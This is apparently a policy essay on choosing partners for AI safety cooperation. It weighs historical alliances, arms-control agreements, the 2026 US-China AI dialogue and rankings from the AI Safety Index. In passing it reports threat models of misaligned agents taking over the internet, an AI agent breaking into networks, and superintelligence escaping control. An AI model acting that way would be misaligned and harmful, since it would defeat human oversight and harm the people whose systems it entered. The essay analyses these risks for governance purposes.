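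The weakest premise is that the party receiving help will not become the greater danger. It may use the help to grow, change leaders, or lose the enemy that made it cooperative. With AI, it could become the greater danger within months. In his January essay, Amodei warned that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may be able to extend its lead until nobody can catch up. Anyone who helps a partner into that position may be unable to correct the mistake.

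Karpf (2026) raises this worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Anthropic, which describes itself as careful. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. If some developer will lead in any case, that is a good reason to prefer Anthropic to a careless leader, but it's no reason to let any leader set the rules by which others judge it.

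### Britain and the Soviet Union, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, promised Stalin help the same day. Britain had been at war for nearly two years, the last without a major ally in Europe. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939, divided Poland with him and attacked Finland. But Germany was a much greater threat to Britain by Walt's criteria. It held the coast across the Channel, had defeated France in six weeks, and had spent months bombing British cities.

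*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argues for an American-Chinese coalition against superintelligence. It quotes Churchill telling the country, "The Russian danger is therefore our danger." Churchill also remarked that he would make "at least a favorable reference to the devil" in Parliament if Hitler invaded hell.

The two governments signed an agreement on 12 July to help each other and not to make a separate peace. Britain benefited greatly. The German army suffered most of its wartime deaths on the Eastern Front, and Germany could not invade Britain while it was fully engaged there. The Soviet Union received tanks, aircraft and raw materials while it was moving much of its industry east, and in 1944 the Western allies opened the large front in France that Stalin had been asking for.

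Britain's material losses were moderate. The Arctic convoys that carried the supplies lost more than eighty merchant ships and sixteen British warships. Its political sacrifices were greater. Britain had gone to war over Poland, but when the Germans announced in 1943 that they had found the graves of Polish officers whom the Soviet secret police had shot at Katyn, the British government avoided blaming its ally. In 1945, it accepted a settlement that left Poland under Soviet domination.

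The Soviet Union did become the main danger to Britain. Churchill had his planners study a war against it in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, and Britain helped to found NATO four years later. Yet the Soviet Union of 1949 was probably less dangerous to Britain than Germany would have been after conquering the Soviet Union. The premise was therefore literally false, but Britain was still right to side with the Soviet Union. The argument requires only a weaker premise, that the partner will later pose less danger than the partnership averts.

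Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested that the United States help whichever side was losing, Germany or the Soviet Union, and let them kill as many of each other as possible, though he did not want Hitler to win under any circumstances. This takes Waltz's advice to an extreme, with the helper changing sides whenever the balance shifts. It might have left the Soviet Union weaker in 1945, but it might also have driven Stalin to make a separate peace, since a partner that expects to be deserted has little reason to keep fighting.

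### The American opening to China, 1971–72

Thirty years later, the United States chose between two communist powers, the Soviet Union and China. Their troops had fought on the border between them in 1969, and the Soviet Union was building up its forces there. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. In this case Walt and Waltz would both have advised siding with China, because it was weaker than the Soviet Union and less able to attack the United States.

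The United States gained leverage over Moscow. Soviet leaders had been delaying a summit, but they agreed to one after Nixon announced his visit to China, and in May 1972 the two superpowers signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms. The Soviet Union also had to plan for a possible war on two fronts. The opening was less useful in Vietnam. Nixon had hoped China would help end the war, but it kept supplying the North. China gained some protection against a Soviet attack and a way out of its isolation. In October 1971 it took over Taiwan's seat at the United Nations, which Washington had tried only half-heartedly to prevent.

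Much of the harm fell on others. In the communiqué that ended Nixon's visit, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan was part of China and said its ultimate objective was to withdraw its forces from the island. Japan, a close ally, learned of the planned visit almost at the same time as the public. Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, carried messages between Washington and Beijing, and Nixon and Kissinger refused to condemn his army's mass killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh, partly to protect this channel.

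Kissinger expected China to become the greater danger eventually. In a White House conversation recorded on 14 February 1972, he told Nixon that the Chinese were, over a historical period, more formidable than the Russians. He predicted that in twenty years a wise successor would lean towards the Russians against the Chinese. He planned to side with the less dangerous power while it remained so, and then to switch.

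The premise held for about two decades, until the Soviet Union collapsed. It looks much worse today, when American governments treat China as their main rival and Amodei puts its ruling party at the top of his list. But the opening to China explains only a small part of China's rise. China grew powerful mainly through its own reforms after 1978 and through trade. Much of that trade took place after the Soviet threat had gone, so the Americans in effect kept helping China long after they had lost their original reason to.

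Kissinger's plan would be harder to follow in an AI partnership. He could expect years of warning before China overtook the Soviet Union, whereas a careless AI developer might overtake a careful leader within a year. Britain could have stopped its convoys at any time, but a chooser can't take back a test method or a model's weights. A partner's future danger matters less when the chooser can withdraw its help, such as access to data centres it controls.

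### Margalit on rotten compromises

The case so far treats the choice as a matter of calculating harm. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that some compromises are wrong whatever they would achieve. He values compromise highly and thinks that people should often accept an unjust peace. But he rejects what he calls rotten compromises, which help to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation.

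Margalit thinks that Churchill was right to side with Stalin against Hitler in 1941, though the case is awkward for him because Stalin had probably killed more people than Hitler by then. He bases this judgment mainly on the two regimes' ideologies, rather than on death tolls or the danger to Britain. Stalin's crimes were monstrous, but his ideology still professed to serve humanity as a whole. Hitler's racism denied that all human beings share a common humanity, which is the assumption on which morality rests. Margalit therefore describes Nazism as radical evil, an attack on morality itself, and holds that one may side with an evil regime to defeat a radically evil one.

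This doesn't excuse everything the allies agreed among themselves. At Yalta in 1945, Britain and the United States promised to return the Soviet citizens their armies had freed, and sent many back by force. The Soviet authorities shot some and sent many others to labour camps. Margalit considers the alliance permissible but regards this part of the bargain as rotten, because it made the Western governments accomplices in the regime's cruelty.

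A defender of the lesser evil would reply that someone who refuses a terrible bargain when the only alternative is worse avoids guilt by letting other people suffer. In 1945, British officials feared that Stalin would delay the return of British prisoners of war in Soviet-held territory if Britain did not cooperate. If refusing would have led to more deaths than agreeing, then on this view a rule against agreeing protects only the negotiator's conscience.

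The reply is powerful when the consequences are clear, but they seldom are. The people Britain handed over were almost certain to suffer, while the benefit was a guess about what Stalin would otherwise have done. The same reasoning also sets no limit on concessions. Once an alliance seems indispensable, each further concession looks smaller than the loss of the alliance, which is how Britain went from silence about Katyn to forced returns. Hannah Arendt observed that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. A fixed limit guards against this, even if it occasionally rules out the better outcome.

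Few agreements on AI safety would come near Margalit's limit. Telling an authoritarian government about an accident doesn't keep it in power, though giving it chips or software for monitoring its population might. Some safety work could also be used for censorship, since methods that stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent could also stop it from discussing a massacre. Margalit's test therefore rules out particular terms more often than it rules out a partner, and whoever is choosing a partner can apply it to each clause of an agreement.

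### An entente of democracies

In October 2024, Amodei applied the argument for the less dangerous party to blocs of states. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. He called this strategy an entente. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, as the United States once shared civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme. Its adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

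Later that month, Tegmark replied that nobody could control the AI that the winner would build. He argued that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, whereas the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, and he thought that developers were much closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most alignment work had trained models not to say bad things but had done little to keep them from having harmful goals. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He added that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company with a real plan would have reason to share it. Even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner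 kept control.

The two positions concern different probabilities. Let *w* be the chance that the democracies get there first, and *c* the chance that whoever gets there can control the result. Suppose that control by democracies is worth 10, control by an authoritarian state 2, and loss of control 0. The expected value of the race is

*c* × [10*w* + 2(1 − *w*)].

Suppose that without an entente *w* is 50% and *c* is 60%, which gives a value of 3.6. An entente that raises *w* to 90% gives 9.2*c*, so it is worthwhile if *c* stays above about 39% despite the extra haste. If authoritarian control is as bad as losing control, that threshold falls to 33%. Amodei's proposal therefore makes sense to someone who thinks that control is likely and that moving faster would make it only slightly less likely. But if *c* is 5% with or without an entente, raising *w* to 90% increases the value only from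 0.30 to 0.46, and almost any alternative to racing would be better.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay identified much the same crux, asking whether loss of control is more likely or worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark answered that a dreadful alternative doesn't make it sensible to build something that would destroy both sides. This is convincing if *c* is close to zero. But the absence of a published plan is only moderate evidence for that, because engineers have often made a technology work before they could prove that it would.

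Tegmark proposed that each country allow every AI tool that meets its national safety standards and keep AGI off the market until developers could show quantitatively that they can control it. He modeled this on the standard for jet engines, which regulators want to fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, but it depends on inspection. A state could enforce strict rules on commercial products while secretly pursuing AGI for its army. If a rival suspected this, it would resume racing to build AGI.

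By 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about speed but kept most of his other views. In January, he still wanted democracies to achieve predominance in AI and to sell China no chips, and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarised his advice to them as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. But he now worried about the coalition he had proposed, in effect doubting that it would remain the less dangerous party. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need but which can turn against them, and wanted to ban them from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

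In September, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The last of his three proposed steps was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. This differed sharply from "scaling quickly", but he still wanted to keep the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to withhold chips and chip-making equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary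 of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

Trying to contain a rival makes it harder to cooperate with it, and China's government responded to the essay with hostility. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to the editor of The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat, but acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders.

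Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but raises a new form of Tegmark's objection. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a state strong. Amodei would presumably answer that slower progress makes control more likely. In the terms used above, Amodei now wants to raise *c* as well as *w*. The two aims conflict less if the whole industry slows down, but a coalition that must stay ahead can slow only as much as its lead allows.

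Tegmark's position seems to have changed much less. In a later post, he criticised people in the AI safety community who regard superintelligence as inevitable and therefore want their own side to build it first. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support for it. Amodei now shares more of Tegmark's alarm about control, but still thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

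## The case for dealing with the most dangerous party

Another option is to approach the most dangerous candidate first, because it has the most room to become safer. An enemy that keeps an agreement only some of the time can reduce risk more than a harmless ally that keeps it faithfully.

Suppose an agreement halves a state's danger if the state keeps it and changes nothing otherwise. A friendly state with a danger of 4 and a 90% chance of keeping the agreement gives an expected reduction of 1.8. The expected reduction is 5 for a hostile state with a danger of 40, even though its chance of keeping the agreement is only 25%. The table, which also uses invented figures, subtracts what the chooser can expect to lose to a partner that cheats.

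| Chooser's loss if the partner cheats | Net benefit with the friendly state | Net benefit with the hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The hostile state is the better partner if the chooser loses less than about 4.9 when a partner cheats. The case for choosing it is therefore strongest for agreements that put little at risk.

Realists can accept this argument because it requires the hostile state only to share an interest on one matter, not to be honest. A chooser can also help the less dangerous party while agreeing on mutual restraint with the more dangerous one, as the United States did in the Cold War when it armed its NATO allies and negotiated with Moscow.

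### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

The classic statement of the argument is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, while many people at the time thought of it as a step towards disarmament, which seemed to require better relations first. Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war came, and to reduce what both sides spent on preparing for it. The two sides might serve these aims by reducing their weapons or by protecting them better.

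Schelling and Halperin were especially concerned about a war that neither side wanted. If striking first brings a large advantage, each side has to worry that the other will strike, and that the other has the same worry. A false alarm could then start a war. Both sides gain from removing the pressure to strike first, even if they are otherwise hostile. Schelling and Halperin also counted informal understandings and one-sided steps as arms control, so enemies that could not agree on a treaty could still cooperate.

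The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is a simple example. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered a settlement. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June and opened it in August. It carried typed messages, because speech is easier to misunderstand. Both sides used encryption machines that were already on the market, so neither had to reveal its secret methods.

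In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely and pointing guns at each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. The navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, to give notice of dangerous exercises and to review complaints every year. Incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. The navies kept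 meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington suspended much of its other business with Moscow.

### Why these agreements held

Neither agreement depended on trust. A government gains almost nothing by refusing to answer a hotline in a crisis. A captain can see at once if another ship is steering towards him and can respond in kind, so a navy that broke the rules would soon face the same behaviour. Neither country gave up any weapons. A side that complied alone would have lost very little, so the trust threshold was close to zero.

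The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in April 1972, had none of these advantages. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Americans had already given up such weapons in 1969, partly because they thought they had little military use, so they lost less than they might have. The Soviet Union broke the agreement about hidden weapons but largely kept the one about ships, which suggests that the subject of an agreement matters at least as much as the partner's character.

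AI poses both visible and hidden dangers. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers is a bit like a warship on a collision course, since the other side will probably notice. Training a dangerous model in secret is closer to the Soviet programme. The case for dealing with an adversary is therefore good for visible conduct, but for hidden development, which may pose most of the danger, it depends on verification.

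Critics could also object that the successful measures were minor. Both countries kept adding to their nuclear arsenals for years after 1963, and nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war. But these measures required almost no sacrifice, so even a small reduction in the risk of war would make them worthwhile.

### Superintelligence as the common enemy

In a November 2025 essay, MIRI's technical governance team treats superintelligence itself as the most dangerous party. This makes China and the United States potential allies against it, much as Britain and the Soviet Union became allies against Germany in 1941. The team has proposed an international agreement to halt the advance of AI capabilities until someone can build superintelligence safely, and the essay explains why rivals might join.

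Rivals and even enemies at war have often joined forces against an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against the Islamic State. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The essay argues that if superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as Nazi Germany, states shouldn't let old grievances keep them from cooperating.

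Members of such a coalition need not be equally convinced of the danger. The author imagines a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some companies and states would still want to build it because they expected unlimited wealth and power. Threats could not reliably deter them, so the coalition would have to make unsafe development impossible. This would be expensive, but at the peak of the Second World War the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war.

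The author prefers this comparison to one with nuclear non-proliferation, which mainly tries to keep weapons from spreading to new owners. The proposed agreement would also stop the superpowers and their companies. It would be temporary, because coalitions last only as long as the threat. The members would use the halt to study the problems superintelligence presents, and would end it once they had solved them.

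The author concedes that a critic could deny that the threat is clear, external or actually defeatable. All three objections are serious.

A clear threat may not be enough to make rivals cooperate. Britain and France tried and failed to form an alliance with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, after Hitler had taken Austria and the Czech lands. The alliance came only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, agreed to stop fighting the Communists only after his own generals kidnapped him in 1936, five years after Japan had seized Manchuria. Rivals may therefore wait until the common enemy attacks, and an attack by a superintelligence might leave them no time to respond. The author expects the threat to become clearer and hopes this will happen early enough. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the sort of warning that could help,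 but the agreements that Washington and Beijing have described since do not limit how capable their AI systems may become.

The second objection to the analogy is stronger. The Allies did not create Nazi Germany, whereas the United States and China would be the most likely builders of superintelligence. A member that deserted this coalition could create the enemy it was formed to stop, so the members would have to inspect each other, as in arms control. The author replies that one can easily imagine "a country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. That may be true once the system exists and has escaped control, but until then a government that expects to control it will see it as a future ally. The members must therefore first agree that nobody can control it.

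Victory would also be hard to define. The coalition against the Islamic State could count the cities it had retaken, but a coalition against superintelligence would succeed as long as nothing happened, possibly for decades, while better algorithms and cheaper chips made cheating easier. Its members might come to doubt that there had ever been a threat. The author answers that the halt would end when researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, but nobody knows whether that would take five years or fifty. So although the analogy explains well why rivals might begin to cooperate, it is a poor explanation of why they would continue.

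### Safer and riskier subjects for rivals

If the subject matters so much, rivals need a way to choose one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of research by the risks that cooperation would bring. They consider four such risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
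- It could help the rival more than it helps the chooser.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in a shared tool.

| Area | Example | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Checks a claim without improving the model |
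| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Writes down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Either side could use it for other purposes |
| Evaluation methods | Tests of a model's skill at cyber-attack | Can reveal how to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals than infrastructure and evaluation, though they don't advise against the other two.

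Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it only has to confirm or refute a claim a partner has already made. Inspectors who check whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset can learn less than evaluators who try to find out what data it used. Rivals can also limit what a check reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, observers could use only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance.

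Inspectors in a data centre may still see its security systems, and a partner that helps design a verification tool could give itself a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

Protocols are less technical and do not require access to anyone's systems. The danger is mostly political, because states and companies often try to write international standards that favour themselves.

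Evaluation is a sensitive area for cooperation because the techniques evaluators use to get a model's best performance on dangerous tasks can also make the model more capable. For example, when researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, developers could use the same instruction in their products. A good test of a dangerous capability also gives anyone who wants that capability a way to measure progress. But rivals could compare tests for false or biased content without much risk, so choosing what to share within an area can matter as much as choosing the area.

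These are reasoned judgments rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't consider how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A subject can be safe to cooperate on because nothing important depends on it. The case for cooperating on verification research is stronger than for most subjects, since it could make riskier agreements possible later. Their historical example is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on measuring nuclear tests, which helped arms-control agreements to progress. The equivalent methods for AI are still immature, and techniques for proving that software meets its specification can't yet handle language models.

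### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments had held few talks on AI before 2026. They met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss it, and that November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

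Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September. Officials discussed AI alongside trade the weekend before, and Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House published the result on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both.

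| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

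"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not mention any such agreement. This disagreement is probably harmless. It matters more that the quoted commitments don't require either government to report anything in particular. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

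The leaders also described different aims. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Several specialists told VOA how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of the Brookings Institution, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She said both leaders should quickly hear about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

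Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him saying that it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

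The incident channel is a sensible subject for cooperation by the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, but whether the exchange on testing is sensible depends on what officials share. They could safely compare rules on when a developer must test a model and who approves the release. Showing each other how to test whether a model can break into a power grid would be much riskier.

### What the November meeting produced

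Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. The article mentions neither an exchange of testing methods nor a date for opening the incident channel.

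China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which found no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the claim is hard to assess because the article does not list them.

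The military promise goes further than the nuclear one of 2024, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time only of major military operations. The promise also lacks most of what made the Incidents at Sea agreement hold. An outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a machine chose a target, and a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour may not be deciding much. In a war, the side that left more to machines might act faster. But commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, so both armies may largely comply without being forced to.

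Several experts had predicted a modest result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said September's agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees those risks. Sisson expected no breakthrough but thought even a small agreement could support later ones.

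The history of the hotline gives some support to Sisson's view, since the two superpowers limited their nuclear arms within a decade of setting it up. But both had learned from coming close to nuclear war in 1962, and the AI incidents of 2026 were much less frightening.

### What a rival gains from talks

Opponents of such talks argue that even without an agreement, talks can help an adversary learn secrets, gain time to catch up, or look more respectable. If they are right, the chooser loses more from a partner that cheats than it would from the broken agreement alone. In the example at the start of this section, a large enough loss made the friendly state the better choice.

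The usual reply is that the chooser can limit these gains by picking the subject of cooperation carefully. This works best for sharing information. In the early 1960s, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. A method for keeping AI agents from escaping their test environment might be similarly safe to share, provided it didn't also make the agents more useful.

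An incident channel requires some disclosure, but Triolo's trigger would limit it. If an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese network, the Chinese may already have noticed, and they would mainly learn from the report that nobody ordered the intrusion.

The objection about time is harder to judge. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute of Asia-Pacific studies in Taiwan, as saying that Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking of all the year's summits, which dealt largely with trade. An incident channel doesn't require anyone to pause, so by itself it gives neither side time to catch up. It could do so indirectly if Washington delayed chip restrictions to protect the talks. In November, however, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced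 chips three days before the presidents met, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

Limiting talks to a narrow subject helps least with the concern that they give the other party legitimacy. Analysts thought Xi had gained standing in Shenzhen by hosting Trump together with President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and he would have gained it whatever the three leaders had said about AI. The rank of the people who hold the talks matters more. Naval officers ran the annual reviews of the Incidents at Sea agreement with little publicity, and Triolo suggested that technical staff could run the AI channel, perhaps through existing safety institutes.

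Using such staff would also make the channel less dependent on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has only two years left in office.

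## Ranking AI developers, and how long a ranking holds

Choosing either the less dangerous partner or the most dangerous one requires ranking the candidates first. The best-known ranking of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices. Max Tegmark chairs the institute, but outside experts do the grading.

The index covers only part of what matters when choosing a developer to cooperate with. Its grades indicate how careless a developer is, since good practices make accidents less likely. The danger a developer poses also depends on how much harm its models could do, which the grades don't measure. The grades are also only indirect evidence of whether the developer would keep an agreement that had become burdensome.

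### How reviewers grade the developers

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies, mainly by how well their models did on a public leaderboard. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from documents the companies published, and some came from journalism and benchmark results. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, and five answered.

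| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and treating risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
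| Information Sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

Seven experts on machine learning and AI governance read the evidence. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains he or she knew best. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with plus and minus grades in between. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores.

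If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would determine about 4% of the overall score, but each of the ten on information sharing would determine less than 2%. But the institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may grade a company's current harms mostly on benchmarks and another mostly on lawsuits. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

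Two of the ten indicators on information sharing concern a company's relations with the institute. One is whether the company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. They probably have little effect on the overall score, but anyone who thinks a ban would be a mistake has no reason to count the second.

### Scores since summer 2025

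The summer and winter 2025 figures come from the July and December editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai is the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
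| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

No company has ever scored above a C+. The reviewers grade companies against fixed standards, not against one another, so a company can rank first without scoring well.

A Winter 2026 edition was due around December, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects.

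### Which places hold over time

The top three companies kept their order from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, while the companies below them changed places a great deal. Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of companies that kept their order minus the number that reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. A value of 0 means that as many pairs reversed as kept their order, which is the average result if the second ranking is random.

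Eight companies appear in both editions, forming 28 pairs. Five pairs reversed order, so the correlation is (23 − 5)/28, or 0.64. But all five reversals were among the companies previously ranked fourth to eighth. Z.ai, Meta and Alibaba Cloud overtook xAI, Meta overtook Z.ai, and Alibaba Cloud overtook DeepSeek. Those five companies form ten pairs, so their correlation is (5 − 5)/10, or zero. Ten pairs are too few to prove that the winter order was worthless, but using it in December to choose between two of these companies would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

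The winter scores already gave reason to expect this. Only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. Since the overall score averages six domains, that is a difference of about one letter grade in a single domain. Google DeepMind, in third place, led xAI by 0.91 points, or nearly a letter grade in every domain.

Some gaps are too small to mean anything. In Summer 2026, Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If five reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company's grade from D to D+, its overall score would rise by the same amount.

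The Future of Life Institute's first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), predates these two. It ranked Google DeepMind second, OpenAI third and Meta last.

| Editions compared | Companies in both | Pairs that reversed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and Summer 2025 | 6 | 3 of 15 | 0.60 |
| Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 | 7 | 1 of 21 | 0.90 |
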